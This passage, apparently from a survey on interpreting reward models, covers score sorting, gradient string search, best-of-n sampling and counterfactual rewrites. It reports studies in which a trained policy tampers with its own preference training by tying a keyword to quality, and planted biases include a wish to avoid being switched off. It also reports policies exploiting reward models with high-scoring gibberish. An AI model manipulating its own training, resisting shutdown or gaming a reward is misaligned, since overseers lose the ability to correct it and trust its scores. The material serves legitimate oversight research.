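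### Distances and categories that match what readers notice

An approximate learner could use many measures of distance between texts, but they don't match what readers notice. The sentences "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is unsafe in pregnancy" differ by one word, so their edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other, is tiny. "Pregnant women can take this medicine" shares no words with the first sentence but means nearly the same thing. An embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar topics close together, can have the same fault, because the safe and unsafe versions are on the same topic.

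The reward distance from the driving study does carry over to text, since any two responses have scores to compare. It led to the worst results with people of the study's three distances, but this is weak evidence against it because the overall effect of the choice of distance was marginal (p = 0.07). A reader of text also cannot see how much reward a response would earn under weights on unnamed directions.

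A learner model for readers would also need to account for the order in which people think. Huang and colleagues suggest that passengers may predict the manoeuvre first and then the exact path. Someone reading a chatbot's answers might similarly predict whether it will refuse a request before considering the wording.

Coverage has a related problem because kinds of text overlap, whereas merging ahead and merging behind exclude each other. One response can refuse half of a request, apologise, and answer the other half in a list. Ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024 combinations. Even if a computer clusters the texts, somebody has to decide how many clusters to make and what counts as similar.

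### Why one text fits many rules

The properties of text also tend to occur together, which was mostly not a problem in the highway example. If response A beats B and is longer, more confident, more formal and more heavily formatted, any of those four properties could explain the result.

Well-chosen pairs of responses can show which property a reward model favours. In one pair, response A is longer and more confident, while B is more formal and more formatted. In another, A is longer and more formal, while B is more confident and more formatted. If the model rewards exactly one of these properties, the two results identify it. For example, the model rewards length if it prefers A in both pairs, and formatting if it prefers B in both. Natural responses rarely separate properties this way, because a longer answer usually has more detail and structure too.

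The bundling seems to extend to the inside of the network. Nadaf used contrasting pairs of texts to extract a direction in the Skywork model's internal state for each of six attributes, then measured the cosine between each direction and w. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosines ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement, with verbosity, helpfulness, formality and confidence in between. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so all six directions line up with w far more closely than chance would predict.

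Confidence and hedging are near-opposites, yet both directions point towards higher reward. Each of the six directions probably captures something the preferred texts had in common, as well as the attribute it is named after.

In Nadaf's behavioural tests, by contrast, the same model gave lower scores to versions of a response that were longer, more confident or more sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear). The tests used only two or three pairs per attribute, too few to show which result is right. They do show that a direction labelled "confidence" may not reliably predict how the score changes when a response becomes more confident.

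Fein and colleagues suggest that some biases are hard to separate out because the misleading properties in preference data correlate with quality and with each other, so a correction along one direction tends to redirect the bias instead of removing it. They found that deleting single directions from reward models worked well for biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, but didn't work for sycophancy or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. A named feature with a single weight may therefore describe a preference for short answers fairly well but a preference for flattery badly.

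### What carries over

Choosing examples that separate hypotheses requires only a list of guesses that each predict the winner of any given pair, not a linear formula, a distance or a best response. The guesses can be plain sentences such as "longer answers score higher". The reward model determines the winner of every pair in a collection, and an algorithm can show the overseer the pair that rules out the most remaining guesses, update the list and repeat. With twenty guesses and 10,000 pairs, this takes 200,000 predictions, which a language model could make. An overseer whose list leaves out the reward model's true preference will still be misled.

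Coverage also remains useful if it applies to attributes instead of whole kinds of behaviour. Merker and colleagues describe a person who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup but ignores how close it passes to a laptop. The robot cannot tell whether the distance is unimportant or the lesson left it out. Likewise, if both responses in every pair are equally polite, an overseer cannot tell whether politeness affects the reward. For each attribute on a list, the examples should include a pair in which the response with more of it wins and, if one exists, a pair in which the response with less of it wins. Ten attributes need at most twenty pairs, far fewer than the 1,024 combinations. The second kind of pair probably matters most, because passengers who saw only one manoeuvre then expected it everywhere.

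Testing by prediction carries over to text with the least change. Passengers picked out the car's trajectory in new scenes, and an overseer can similarly predict which of two responses to a new prompt the reward model scores higher. Running the model shows whether the prediction is correct. Nobody has to agree on features or put the objective into words.

Two details of the driving test are worth copying. In each scene, the wrong trajectories earned clearly less reward than the right one, and the test included one scene for each manoeuvre that involved the other car. A test for text would similarly leave out pairs with nearly equal scores and include pairs in which the longer or more polished response loses. Some of its prompts should also come from topics that the examples did not cover, because a test that resembles the examples will overstate what the overseer has learned.

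## What do the highest- and lowest-scoring texts reveal?

There are too many possible 100-token responses to check them all and find the one a reward model scores highest, but a computer can score and sort every one-token response. A reward model built on Gemma, Google's family of open language models, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and one built on Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000.

Christian and colleagues did this for ten open reward models in a 2025 study. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which calls for a short answer that is clearly good or bad. The tokens included words and pieces of words in many languages, emoji, and fragments of code.

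The robot's algorithm needs a list of candidate objectives before it can look for scenes that distinguish them. An overseer can sort answers by score without such a list, and reading the highest- and lowest-scoring ones may reveal a preference that nobody would have thought to include.

### Two reward models from one developer

Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer, who trained both on the same preference data. One started from a Gemma model and the other from a Llama model.

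| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top answers | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "HOPE", "JOY" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "imagination", "opportunity" |
| Among the bottom answers | Violent crimes, slurs, profanities, "pathologist", "ransomware" | Code fragments such as ".assertFalse", words for gay people, "jihadists" |
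| Highest score | 4.56 | 3.36 |
| Average score | −5.28 | −6.78 |
| Lowest score | −9.63 | −11.43 |

In the Gemma-based model, "sonder" outscored "hope" and "joy". The writer John Koenig invented the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. In the Llama-based model, three versions of "freedom" ranked above the first "LOVE".

The researchers suggest that the lowest-scoring texts reflect a training emphasis on avoiding harm in the Gemma-based model and on being helpful in the Llama-based one. That explanation is doubtful because both models were trained on the same preference data. The difference more likely comes from the starting models, and later experiments support this.

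In both models, the best answers score much further from the average than the worst ones do. The top score is about seven standard deviations above the average in the Gemma-based model and about six in the Llama-based one, while the bottom score is only about three below in each. All ten models had a long tail of high scores, though in one it was barely visible. This skew makes sense for a network meant to identify good responses, but it makes the bottom of the list less informative. The Gemma-based model's lowest twenty or so tokens all score within 0.4 points of each other, so their order means little.

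The sorted list also contains some unplanned comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" 4.56, "love" 4.34 and "Love" 4.28, so writing the word in all capitals added about 0.2 points over lowercase. The Llama-based model also scored "LOVE" above "love", by almost a full point, but it scored "freedom" slightly above "Freedom". Researchers can learn more about what earns a high score from contrasts like these than from the top-scoring word, and they can create such contrasts on purpose by editing one attribute of a text.

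### The best thing and the worst thing

Christian and colleagues compared how words scored as answers to two questions, one asking for the best thing ever and the other for the worst. Many words scored badly for both questions, some scored well for one and badly for the other, and a few scored well for both, including "sonder" and evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible". If a word's score depended only on how good the thing it names is, the second ranking would be the reverse of the first.

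The researchers then used two dictionaries in which experts had rated how positive or negative words are. When the question was about the best thing, scores in nine of the ten models differed more between mildly and very positive words than between mildly and very negative ones. When the question was about the worst thing, the models were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, though the effect was significant in only five of the ten. People show a similar pattern, paying more attention to an option's good points when choosing what to take and to its bad points when choosing what to reject.

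Raters are usually asked which response is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may make reward models insensitive to differences among bad responses, a sensitivity they need if training is to steer a policy away from harm. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a reward model on judgements of which response is worse.

Common English words also scored higher than rare ones. This was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words tend to be more common, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. The effect then remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The evidence for a preference for common words is therefore good for the negative question and weak for the positive ones. If the preference is real,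 it matters for training, because the penalty for moving away from the starting policy already favours common words. Christian and colleagues think it may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots.

### How far do the rankings agree with people?

The one-word lists have no human ranking to compare with, so Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and pick the one they rank higher. The site had collected about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users on more than 7,000 items, and ranks the items from these choices with the Elo system from chess. The researchers had the reward models score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

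They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau between two reward models was 0.55, so they ordered about 78 percent of pairs the same way. The average tau between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, so they ordered about 65 percent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings.

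Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank across the models was 320. "Electronics" ranked 78th for people and about 3,966th for the models. Agreement was even weaker at the extremes, with a tau of 0.19 among the 100 items people ranked highest and 0.08, which is close to chance, among the 100 they ranked lowest.

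A tau of 0.29 doesn't show that the reward models are bad stand-ins for people. Visitors to the site saw pictures, answered a slightly different question, and were not a representative sample. The researchers also had no data on individual users, so they could not check how closely two groups of people would agree. The 0.55 is easier to interpret because all the models answered the same question about the same items. Developers are mistaken to treat high-ranking reward models as interchangeable.

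### Names of identity groups

The website's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it about 6,591st on average, one of the largest gaps. The one-word search gave similar results, with a word for Black people near the bottom of the Gemma-based list and words for gay people near the bottom of the Llama-based one.

Christian and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. Names of groups appear often in abusive text, which raters reject, and less often in ordinary text, which they accept. A model trained on examples where a group's name appears mostly in rejected text may learn to give the name itself a low score. Researchers have documented a similar problem in hate-speech detectors, which flag harmless sentences for containing a word such as "Muslim". However, Christian and colleagues did not trace the scores to the training data, so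 their explanation remains a hypothesis.

In a search for longer strings, "Jews" appeared alongside meaningless code fragments in the lowest-scoring answers to both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". This suggests that the word lowers the score whatever the question is. A low score on only one of the questions would be harder to interpret, since few people would call any group of people the greatest thing ever, and a reward model should give a group's name a low score as an answer to "the worst thing ever".

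This is probably the most useful result for an overseer, because someone listing guesses about a reward model would include length, confidence and flattery but would easily leave out a penalty for naming a minority.

### Searching for longer strings

A Gemma-based model has about 65 billion possible two-token answers, so scoring all of them is impractical. Christian and colleagues instead adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that other researchers designed to find strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training.

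The search starts from some string, such as a row of x's. The network's gradient, which measures how the score would respond to small changes in the input, gives a rough estimate of which token swaps would raise the score. The algorithm tries a set of those swaps, scores the resulting strings, keeps a high-scoring one and repeats. It never adds or removes tokens, so the final string is as long as the starting one. To find the lowest-scoring strings, the researchers searched for swaps that lower the score instead.

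With the two-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, the search for the greatest thing in one word found "LIFE." preceded by the two asterisks that start bold text. This scored 9.45, more than double the best single token's 4.56, although the extra tokens were only punctuation and formatting. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, without "in one word", a longer search found a string that scored 9.68. It began "Ultimate answer & undervalued", mentioned authentic love and ended with "Cheers friend!" Another search started from a sentence saying that the question is subjective and reached 9.34 with a garbled version of the same point. Answers that stress subjectivity also scored well for the worst thing.

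None of these strings is grammatical, mainly because the search doesn't select for grammar. A language model chooses each word partly by how well it follows the previous ones, but this algorithm uses only the score, so it will make a sentence ungrammatical to gain a tenth of a point. The reward model doesn't prevent this because it was trained on comparisons between responses that were nearly all fluent, and comparing two grammatical responses doesn't teach it to penalize bad grammar.

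The one-token result is a proven maximum, but the search also isn't guaranteed to find the best longer string. It can get stuck at a string that no single token swap improves, which is why different starting strings led to different winners.

Still, the highest-scoring texts contain recognisable themes (warmth, love, bold text, emoji, the view that everything is subjective), and an overseer can use these to form guesses and test them on ordinary text.

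### What reward models inherit

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so some of its preferences could come from that model rather than from raters. The 2025 study had hinted at this, because the choice of base model explained about a quarter of the variation in how differently the ten reward models ranked tokens. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with the same ten models and 54 versions of the question, half about good things and half about bad ones.

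The researchers used psychologists' lists of two kinds of words. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", are about pursuing one's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", are about relationships. For positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions.

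The difference between the two families was medium-sized and only relative. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they too favoured communion.

The researchers found the same split in the underlying language models, before any reward training. To measure it, they turned the formula for the ideal policy around. If a reward r turns a starting policy into a final one, then the two policies also determine the reward:

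$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{final}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)} + c$$

where c is the same for every answer to the prompt. Any two language models therefore define an imaginary reward, the one that would turn the first into the second, and it is possible to list its favourite words.

The raw formula gives a useless list because it uses only the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Suppose a junk token has a probability of one in a trillion in the first model and one in a billion in the second, while "Freedom" goes from 5 percent to 50 percent. The junk token ranks higher because its probability grew a thousandfold and that of "Freedom" only tenfold, although neither model is likely to write the junk token. The researchers fixed this by multiplying each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. The junk token then scores almost zero and "Freedom" scores about 0.63.

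Under the corrected measure, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token for the imaginary reward that turns a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. "Love" was the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

To measure how much of this remains after training on raters' preferences, the researchers trained their own reward models. They gave a Gemma model and a Llama model the same comparisons and settings, and ran the one-token search after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped changing about a third of the way through training, before it had closed. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. The source of the comparisons made little difference. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of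 models, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons.

The widest gap that remained after training on a lot of data was in a family of reward models called GRMs, which had more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve that model's values. The "love" and "freedom" models in the table above are GRMs, so that comparison probably exaggerates how much a typical reward model inherits from its base model.

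A reward model's highest-scoring words are not a reliable summary of what raters wanted. Two models that learned from the same raters gave different words the highest scores, and these preferences may come partly from pretraining. Inherited preferences may show most in one-word answers, because raters normally compare long responses. An overseer can run the same search on the base model to see which preferences were already there.

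### The best of n ordinary answers

An overseer who wants realistic text can have a language model write n responses to a prompt and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Lambert stresses that this method, called best-of-n sampling, doesn't change the language model itself. The selected responses show which kinds of text the reward model scores highest among those the language model actually writes.

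A larger n extends the search, but best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as before, because a response can win only if it is one of the n draws. If a policy writes a certain kind of response one time in a thousand, 16 draws have about a 1.6 percent chance of including at least one, and it takes about 693 draws to reach a 50 percent chance. Training with a small β does not cap the increase in a response's probability in this way.

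Best-of-n also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A response that scores 2.0 beats one that scores 0.5, just as it would if it scored 200, but in training the larger gap would push the policy far harder. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can lead to worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

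Raising n changes which responses win. Suppose one response in 200 contains a worthless trick that the reward model scores above everything else. With n = 4, a response with the trick wins about 2 percent of the time, and the selection mostly picks better answers. With n = 16 it wins 8 percent of the time, and with n = 256, 72 percent. As n grows, the quality of the selected responses first improves and then collapses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more cautious form of best-of-n, describes this rise and fall as a common pattern.

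The same approach works for images. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) used best-of-n to examine five image reward models separately from any training, keeping the best of 16, 64 and 256 pictures. With a reward based on BLIP-2, a model that links pictures and text, the selected pictures got worse as n grew. An overseer can do the same with text by comparing the selected responses at several values of n. The responses at n = 1 are the policy's normal output, so any trait that becomes more common as n rises is either one the reward model scores highly or one that accompanies it.

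### How a keyword can ride on quality

That last possibility is a serious problem for reading the highest- and lowest-scoring texts, as an experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows. The paper studies whether a language model can influence its own training, given that raters usually compare responses the model wrote.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to produce two kinds of response whenever a prompt contained the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe and repeatedly mentioned "AI", and the other was unhelpful or harmful and never mentioned it. They sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the best and worst response to each prompt.

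In 41 percent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12 percent only the rejected response did. When twenty people labelled 1,000 prompts in the same way, the figures were similar, at 36 percent and 1.3 percent. The raters were not favouring the keyword itself. When GPT-4.1 compared responses that differed only in the keyword, it preferred the one without it 79 percent of the time.

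Hahm and colleagues then ran best-of-n with the new reward model. The share of winners that mentioned "AI" rose from 20 percent at n = 1 to 60 percent at n = 16. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model raised it to 100 percent. They repeated the best-of-n test with nine other planted biases, and the bias grew every time. These biases included sexist claims, advertising for Nike and a desire to avoid being switched off.

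So far, the top-scoring texts would have given an overseer an accurate impression, since this reward model did favor the keyword. It scored the "AI" version higher in 77 percent of pairs that were otherwise nearly identical. But Hahm and colleagues also tested four outside reward models that had not been trained on the tampered data. The table shows each model's average scores for responses with and without the keyword, first in nearly identical pairs and then in the responses drawn for best-of-n. Scores are comparable only within a row.

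| Reward model | Nearly identical pairs: with "AI" | Without "AI" | Best-of-n draws: with "AI" | Without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 3.18 | 7.70 | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 8.96 | 10.53 | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 2.75 | 3.11 | 2.44 | 1.42 |

All four reward models passed the keyword test, since they scored the version with "AI" lower. But they gave higher scores to responses containing "AI" when the policy wrote them, and the keyword became more common among the winning responses as n grew.

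The Skywork row shows how both can be true. Adding the keyword to an otherwise similar response lowered its score by about 4.5 points, yet the policy's "AI" responses scored about 31 points higher than its other responses. If the keyword lowered scores by the same amount there, the "AI" responses must have gained about 36 points from other differences, mostly because they were helpful and safe while the others weren't.

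The winning responses look much the same for all five reward models and often mention "AI", but only the first model favours the term. Someone who read only those responses would wrongly conclude that the other four favour it too. Researchers risk the same mistake when they name a network's internal features after the texts that activate them most.

The overseer would still correctly predict the policy's behaviour, because training the policy against any of the five reward models would probably make it say "AI" more often. The mistake would come later, for example if a developer tried to fix the problem by penalising the keyword in the reward model, when four of the five already penalised it.

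Hahm and colleagues checked this explanation by changing how strongly the keyword went with quality. When the "AI" responses were only slightly better than the others, the share of winners with the keyword still rose, from 11 to 33 percent. When the two kinds were equally good, it didn't rise. They also built a version of the policy that mixed the two kinds on every prompt, whether or not the prompt contained "can you". The keyword appeared in 45 percent of its responses at n = 1, then 65, 82, 94 and 97 percent as n doubled up to 16. If an "AI" response had won whenever one was drawn, the figures from n = 2 on would have been 70, 91, 99 and nearly 100 percent, so the better kind usually won.

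To isolate the reward model's effect, Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary language models, in which the keyword wasn't associated with quality, against reward models that had learned from the tampered data. The keyword's frequency rose from 10 to 21 percent in one and from 11 to 15 percent in the other. A reward model that favors the keyword can therefore spread it even without that association in the policy, though the effect was much weaker in this experiment.

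The setup is artificial because the researchers built the policy for the test and deliberately made its keyword-free responses bad. They leave open whether such a link between keyword and quality arises in normal training. But milder links between style and quality, such as between length and detail, seem common, and the result for slightly better responses suggests that a small link is enough.

This also points to a trade-off between the ways of finding extremes. Searching every token, or every string that a gradient suggests, separates properties that usually occur together, but it leads to text that nobody writes. Best-of-n only finds text that a policy writes, so all the properties that occur together in that policy's text stay together.

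### Training a policy against the score alone

Training a policy hard against a reward model is also a way to search for high-scoring texts, and it can go much further than best-of-n. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed the usual limits on this search. They trained language models on the score alone, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy and no requirement that the output be natural language.

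Their main target was the Skywork reward model from the table above, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average. The trained policies produced streams of repeated fragments, code and scraps of different languages, which averaged 33.6 in one version of the experiment and 43.8 in the other. In the second version, all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A second reward model, built on Qwen, failed in the same way.

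Gibberish that the reward models score highly is rare, and it took training to find it. Random tokens scored −3.4 with the Skywork model, far below GPT-5's score.

Reading the text tells an overseer almost nothing about why it scored well. It has no theme, unlike the strings about love and subjectivity. Even which part of it raised the score is unclear. In one version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored shortened versions of the 2,048-token responses. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7, and the full response scored more than 30. The last eighth of the text therefore raised the score more than everything before it, but it had this effect only when it followed the earlier text.

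Such texts matter only if a real policy would ever write them. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a 2,048-token gibberish string a one in ten chance, which is generous. The whole string then has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁴⁸. It scores about 26 points above GPT-5's average, so with β at 1 the ideal policy multiplies its odds against an ordinary answer by e²⁶, or a few hundred billion, which is far too little to make the string likely. With β at 0.001, the value Hahm and colleagues used, the factor has more than 11,000 digits, and in theory the ideal policy would write little except gibberish.

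Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy has produced, and a policy that begins with ordinary text would practically never produce that string. When Hahm and colleagues trained their policy with such a small penalty, it ended up writing fluent, helpful answers that mentioned "AI" too often. Training is also unlikely to reinforce high-scoring one-word answers, such as "sonder", because a starting policy almost never gives them. Christian and colleagues say in their 2025 study that they do not know how the preferences they found interact with the starting policy during training.

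The extremes most relevant to training are therefore the ones a policy can reach from its starting point. Best-of-n sampling finds the nearest of these, but it needs an impractical number of samples to find a failure that occurs once in a million responses. Finding rarer failures in fluent text requires a search that uses the score as a guide and a language model to keep the text readable.

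## What do pairs of texts that differ in one respect reveal?

Hahm and colleagues had to score pairs of responses that differed in little besides the keyword "AI" to tell that four of their reward models penalised it. Researchers usually get such pairs by asking a language model for a counterfactual rewrite, which changes one attribute of a response and as little else as possible. If the score changes, the attribute is probably responsible. As far as Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) knew, they were the first to explain a reward model's choices this way, in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*.

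### Rewrites that flip the choice

Their method starts with a prompt, two responses and the reward model's choice between them. For each of fifteen fixed attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, clarity, assertiveness and verbosity, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o finds the relevant words in each response and uses them to rewrite it. The rewrites make the chosen response worse in that respect and the rejected one better. The reward model then scores all thirty rewrites, and the researchers sort them by whether its choice changes.

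Suppose a reward model scores the winning response 2.0 and the losing one 0.5. A less polite version of the winner scores 1.2 and still wins, but a less correct version scores 0.1 and loses. Reducing correctness lowered the score by more than the 1.5-point gap between the responses, while reducing politeness lowered it by less. If the loser had scored 1.5 instead, both rewrites would have flipped the choice. Whether a rewrite flips the choice therefore depends on how close the original scores were, as well as on the attribute changed.

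Jiang and colleagues tested three small reward models on three datasets of human comparisons. The rewrites included at least one flip from the winner's side and one from the loser's in 80 percent of comparisons about helpfulness, 69 percent of those about harmlessness and 33 percent of those from HelpSteer2, where the responses are much longer. When GPT-4o reworded the responses at random, the figures were 21, 22 and 4 percent.

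The rewrites changed a lot of text for pairs meant to differ in one respect. In the two datasets of short responses, roughly six words in ten differed from the original. Without the instruction to stay close to the relevant words, GPT-4o changed even more, and on the helpfulness data the share of comparisons in which each response had at least one rewrite that left the choice unchanged fell from 74 to 13 percent. In the other 87 percent, every rewrite of at least one response flipped the choice, so the flips from rewriting that response can't show an overseer which attributes matter. The prompt asks for a better or worse response to the question as well as a change in the attribute, so a rewrite labelled "assertiveness" may have lost quality in other ways. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reuses these prompts to look for failures. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*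 (2025) uses a stricter prompt, which instructs the language model to preserve every other aspect of the response.

Still, the method detected a training difference that the researchers already knew about. They counted how often the rewrite for each attribute flipped the model's choice. Of the three models, only the one they call v2 had trained on the harmlessness data. On that data, v2 was most sensitive to harmlessness, evasiveness, privacy and neutrality when GPT-4o made the winning response worse. The other two models showed a different pattern.

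The method also revealed a preference that nobody had listed. A user had asked about betting on dog fights, and the winning response avoided answering. Inserting "the hell" into that response raised the score that v2 gave it, as well as the score from one of two larger models that the researchers checked. To test how far this preference held, they collected 110 similar cases, in which a response dodged a harmful question by asking something like "What do you mean?" The ruder version won 75, 51 and 56 percent of the time with the three small models, and 30 and 15 percent of the time with the two larger ones.

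Another example is less convincing. Two reward models preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number over one that tried to find out about its owner. Changing any one of the five attributes that mattered most to v1 flipped its choice, but only two such changes flipped v2's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2 had a more trustworthy basis for its preference. But v2 would also flip less often if its original scores for the two responses were further apart, whatever the basis for its preference.

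### Correcting for what the rewriter changes by accident

A language model asked to edit one attribute of a text often changes others too, for example by fixing typos, smoothing the grammar or tidying the layout. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting the rewrite.

Suppose a polite response scores 3.1, and a language model's rewrite without the politeness scores 2.2. The naive estimate is that politeness adds 0.9 points. The language model then puts the politeness back, and this third version scores 2.8. That is 0.3 points below the original, perhaps because the first edit lost a vivid phrase. Both rewrites would lack that phrase, so the fair comparison is between them, and the corrected effect is 2.8 − 2.2 = 0.6. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 0.9 implies that a rater would prefer the polite version 71 percent of the time, and a difference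 of 0.6 implies 65 percent.

The reasoning takes one line of algebra. Assume that a score is the sum of a part that depends on the attribute, $a_1$ with it and $a_0$ without it, and a part that depends on whatever the rewriter changes by accident, $e'$ after the first rewrite and $e''$ after the second. Then

$$r(\text{restored}) - r(\text{removed}) = (a_1 + e'') - (a_0 + e') = (a_1 - a_0) + (e'' - e')$$

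If the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change when adding the attribute as when removing it, the last term averages to zero over many responses. If a response lacks the attribute to begin with, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it.

This proof needs both assumptions. The correction fails if the rewriter fixes typos only when it makes a text more polite, or if typos change the reward only in polite texts. The correction also gives an average, so 0.6 may be far from the effect for any single response. If the second rewrite restores only part of the politeness, the corrected effect is too small.

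Reber and colleagues tested the method on a question with a known answer: whether starting a film review with a vowel changes its reward, which it should not. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

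Across several leading reward models, simply comparing long and short responses gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mostly an artefact of such simple comparisons. They print eight randomly chosen answers with scores from ArmoRM. One is a short, all-lowercase answer about shooter games that scored 0.117. The longer version scored 0.155, but when GPT-4o shortened it again, it scored 0.147, so most of the gain came from cleaning up the text. Averaged over the eight answers, the estimated effect of length is about 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double one. Eight answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show how the artefact arises.

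This seems to clash with the biases for and against length that Fein and colleagues found. But a rewriter told to lengthen an answer may add information, repetition or both, and a reward model may score these differently. The wording of the instruction therefore affects which of these a pair tests. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, describe length bias as a confusion of verbosity with quality, and train reward models on rewritten pairs that separate the two.

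Some attributes don't apply to every text. When GPT-4o was told to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it wrote a version asking whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues therefore checked samples by eye and kept to datasets where the attribute made sense. They also found that adding an attribute and removing it can have effects of quite different sizes, so both are worth testing.

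### Explanations in words, tested by editing

Both methods need someone to name the attributes in advance. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose them instead. Given a prompt, two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, it writes a few short explanations, called mechanisms, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it" and "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity."

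The training has two stages:

1. GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs, and a smaller language model, the explainer, learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs, and a third language model tests each one by editing. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scored response, which should lower it. Mechanisms that pass both tests become good examples and the others bad ones. The explainer then trains on the contrast with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred outputs likelier and rejected ones less likely.

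Before editing, the language model must find short phrases in the higher-scored response that show the behaviour, and check that the lower-scored response lacks it. The edits then stay close to those phrases.

He and colleagues compared the trained explainers with untrained GPT-4o and with the attribute list of Jiang and colleagues on 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms per pair. The table shows the share of mechanisms that passed both tests, then the share that let another language model pick out the higher-scored response. Each row uses the trained explainer whose mechanisms passed both tests most often.

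| Reward model | Both tests: 2024 list | GPT-4o | Trained | Prediction: 2024 list | GPT-4o | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 48% | 74% | 75% | 92% |
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 23% | 35% | 41% | 72% | 79% | 86% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 45% | 74% | 77% | 88% |

The gain came from the feedback, because after the first stage the best explainer on FsfairX passed both tests only 32 percent of the time, slightly less often than the GPT-4o it had imitated. The comparison with the 2024 method is less fair, because He and colleagues tested only three attributes for each pair, which GPT-4o picked from the list, whereas Jiang and colleagues would have tested all fifteen to see which ones flipped the choice.

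Even the best explainer failed at least one test for more than half of its mechanisms. Its explanations are fluent and usually name a real difference between the responses, but most of the time the evidence that this difference changed the score is missing or one-sided. GPT-4o's explanations are closer to what an overseer would get by asking a chatbot why one response won, and nearly two-thirds of its mechanisms failed at least one test. An overseer should treat an explanation as a guess until they have tested it, which takes only two edits and two new scores.

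An explanation that fails the test may still be right, since the edit may have damaged something else. Passing isn't strong evidence for an explanation, because any change in the expected direction counts, however small. In one pair, the user asked why waves are always on land. The better response scored 4.6 and the worse one −4.2, and the proposed explanation was that the better response invites the user to say which kind of wave they mean. Removing the invitation lowered that response's score by 0.3, which was enough to pass but accounts for little of the 8.8-point gap.

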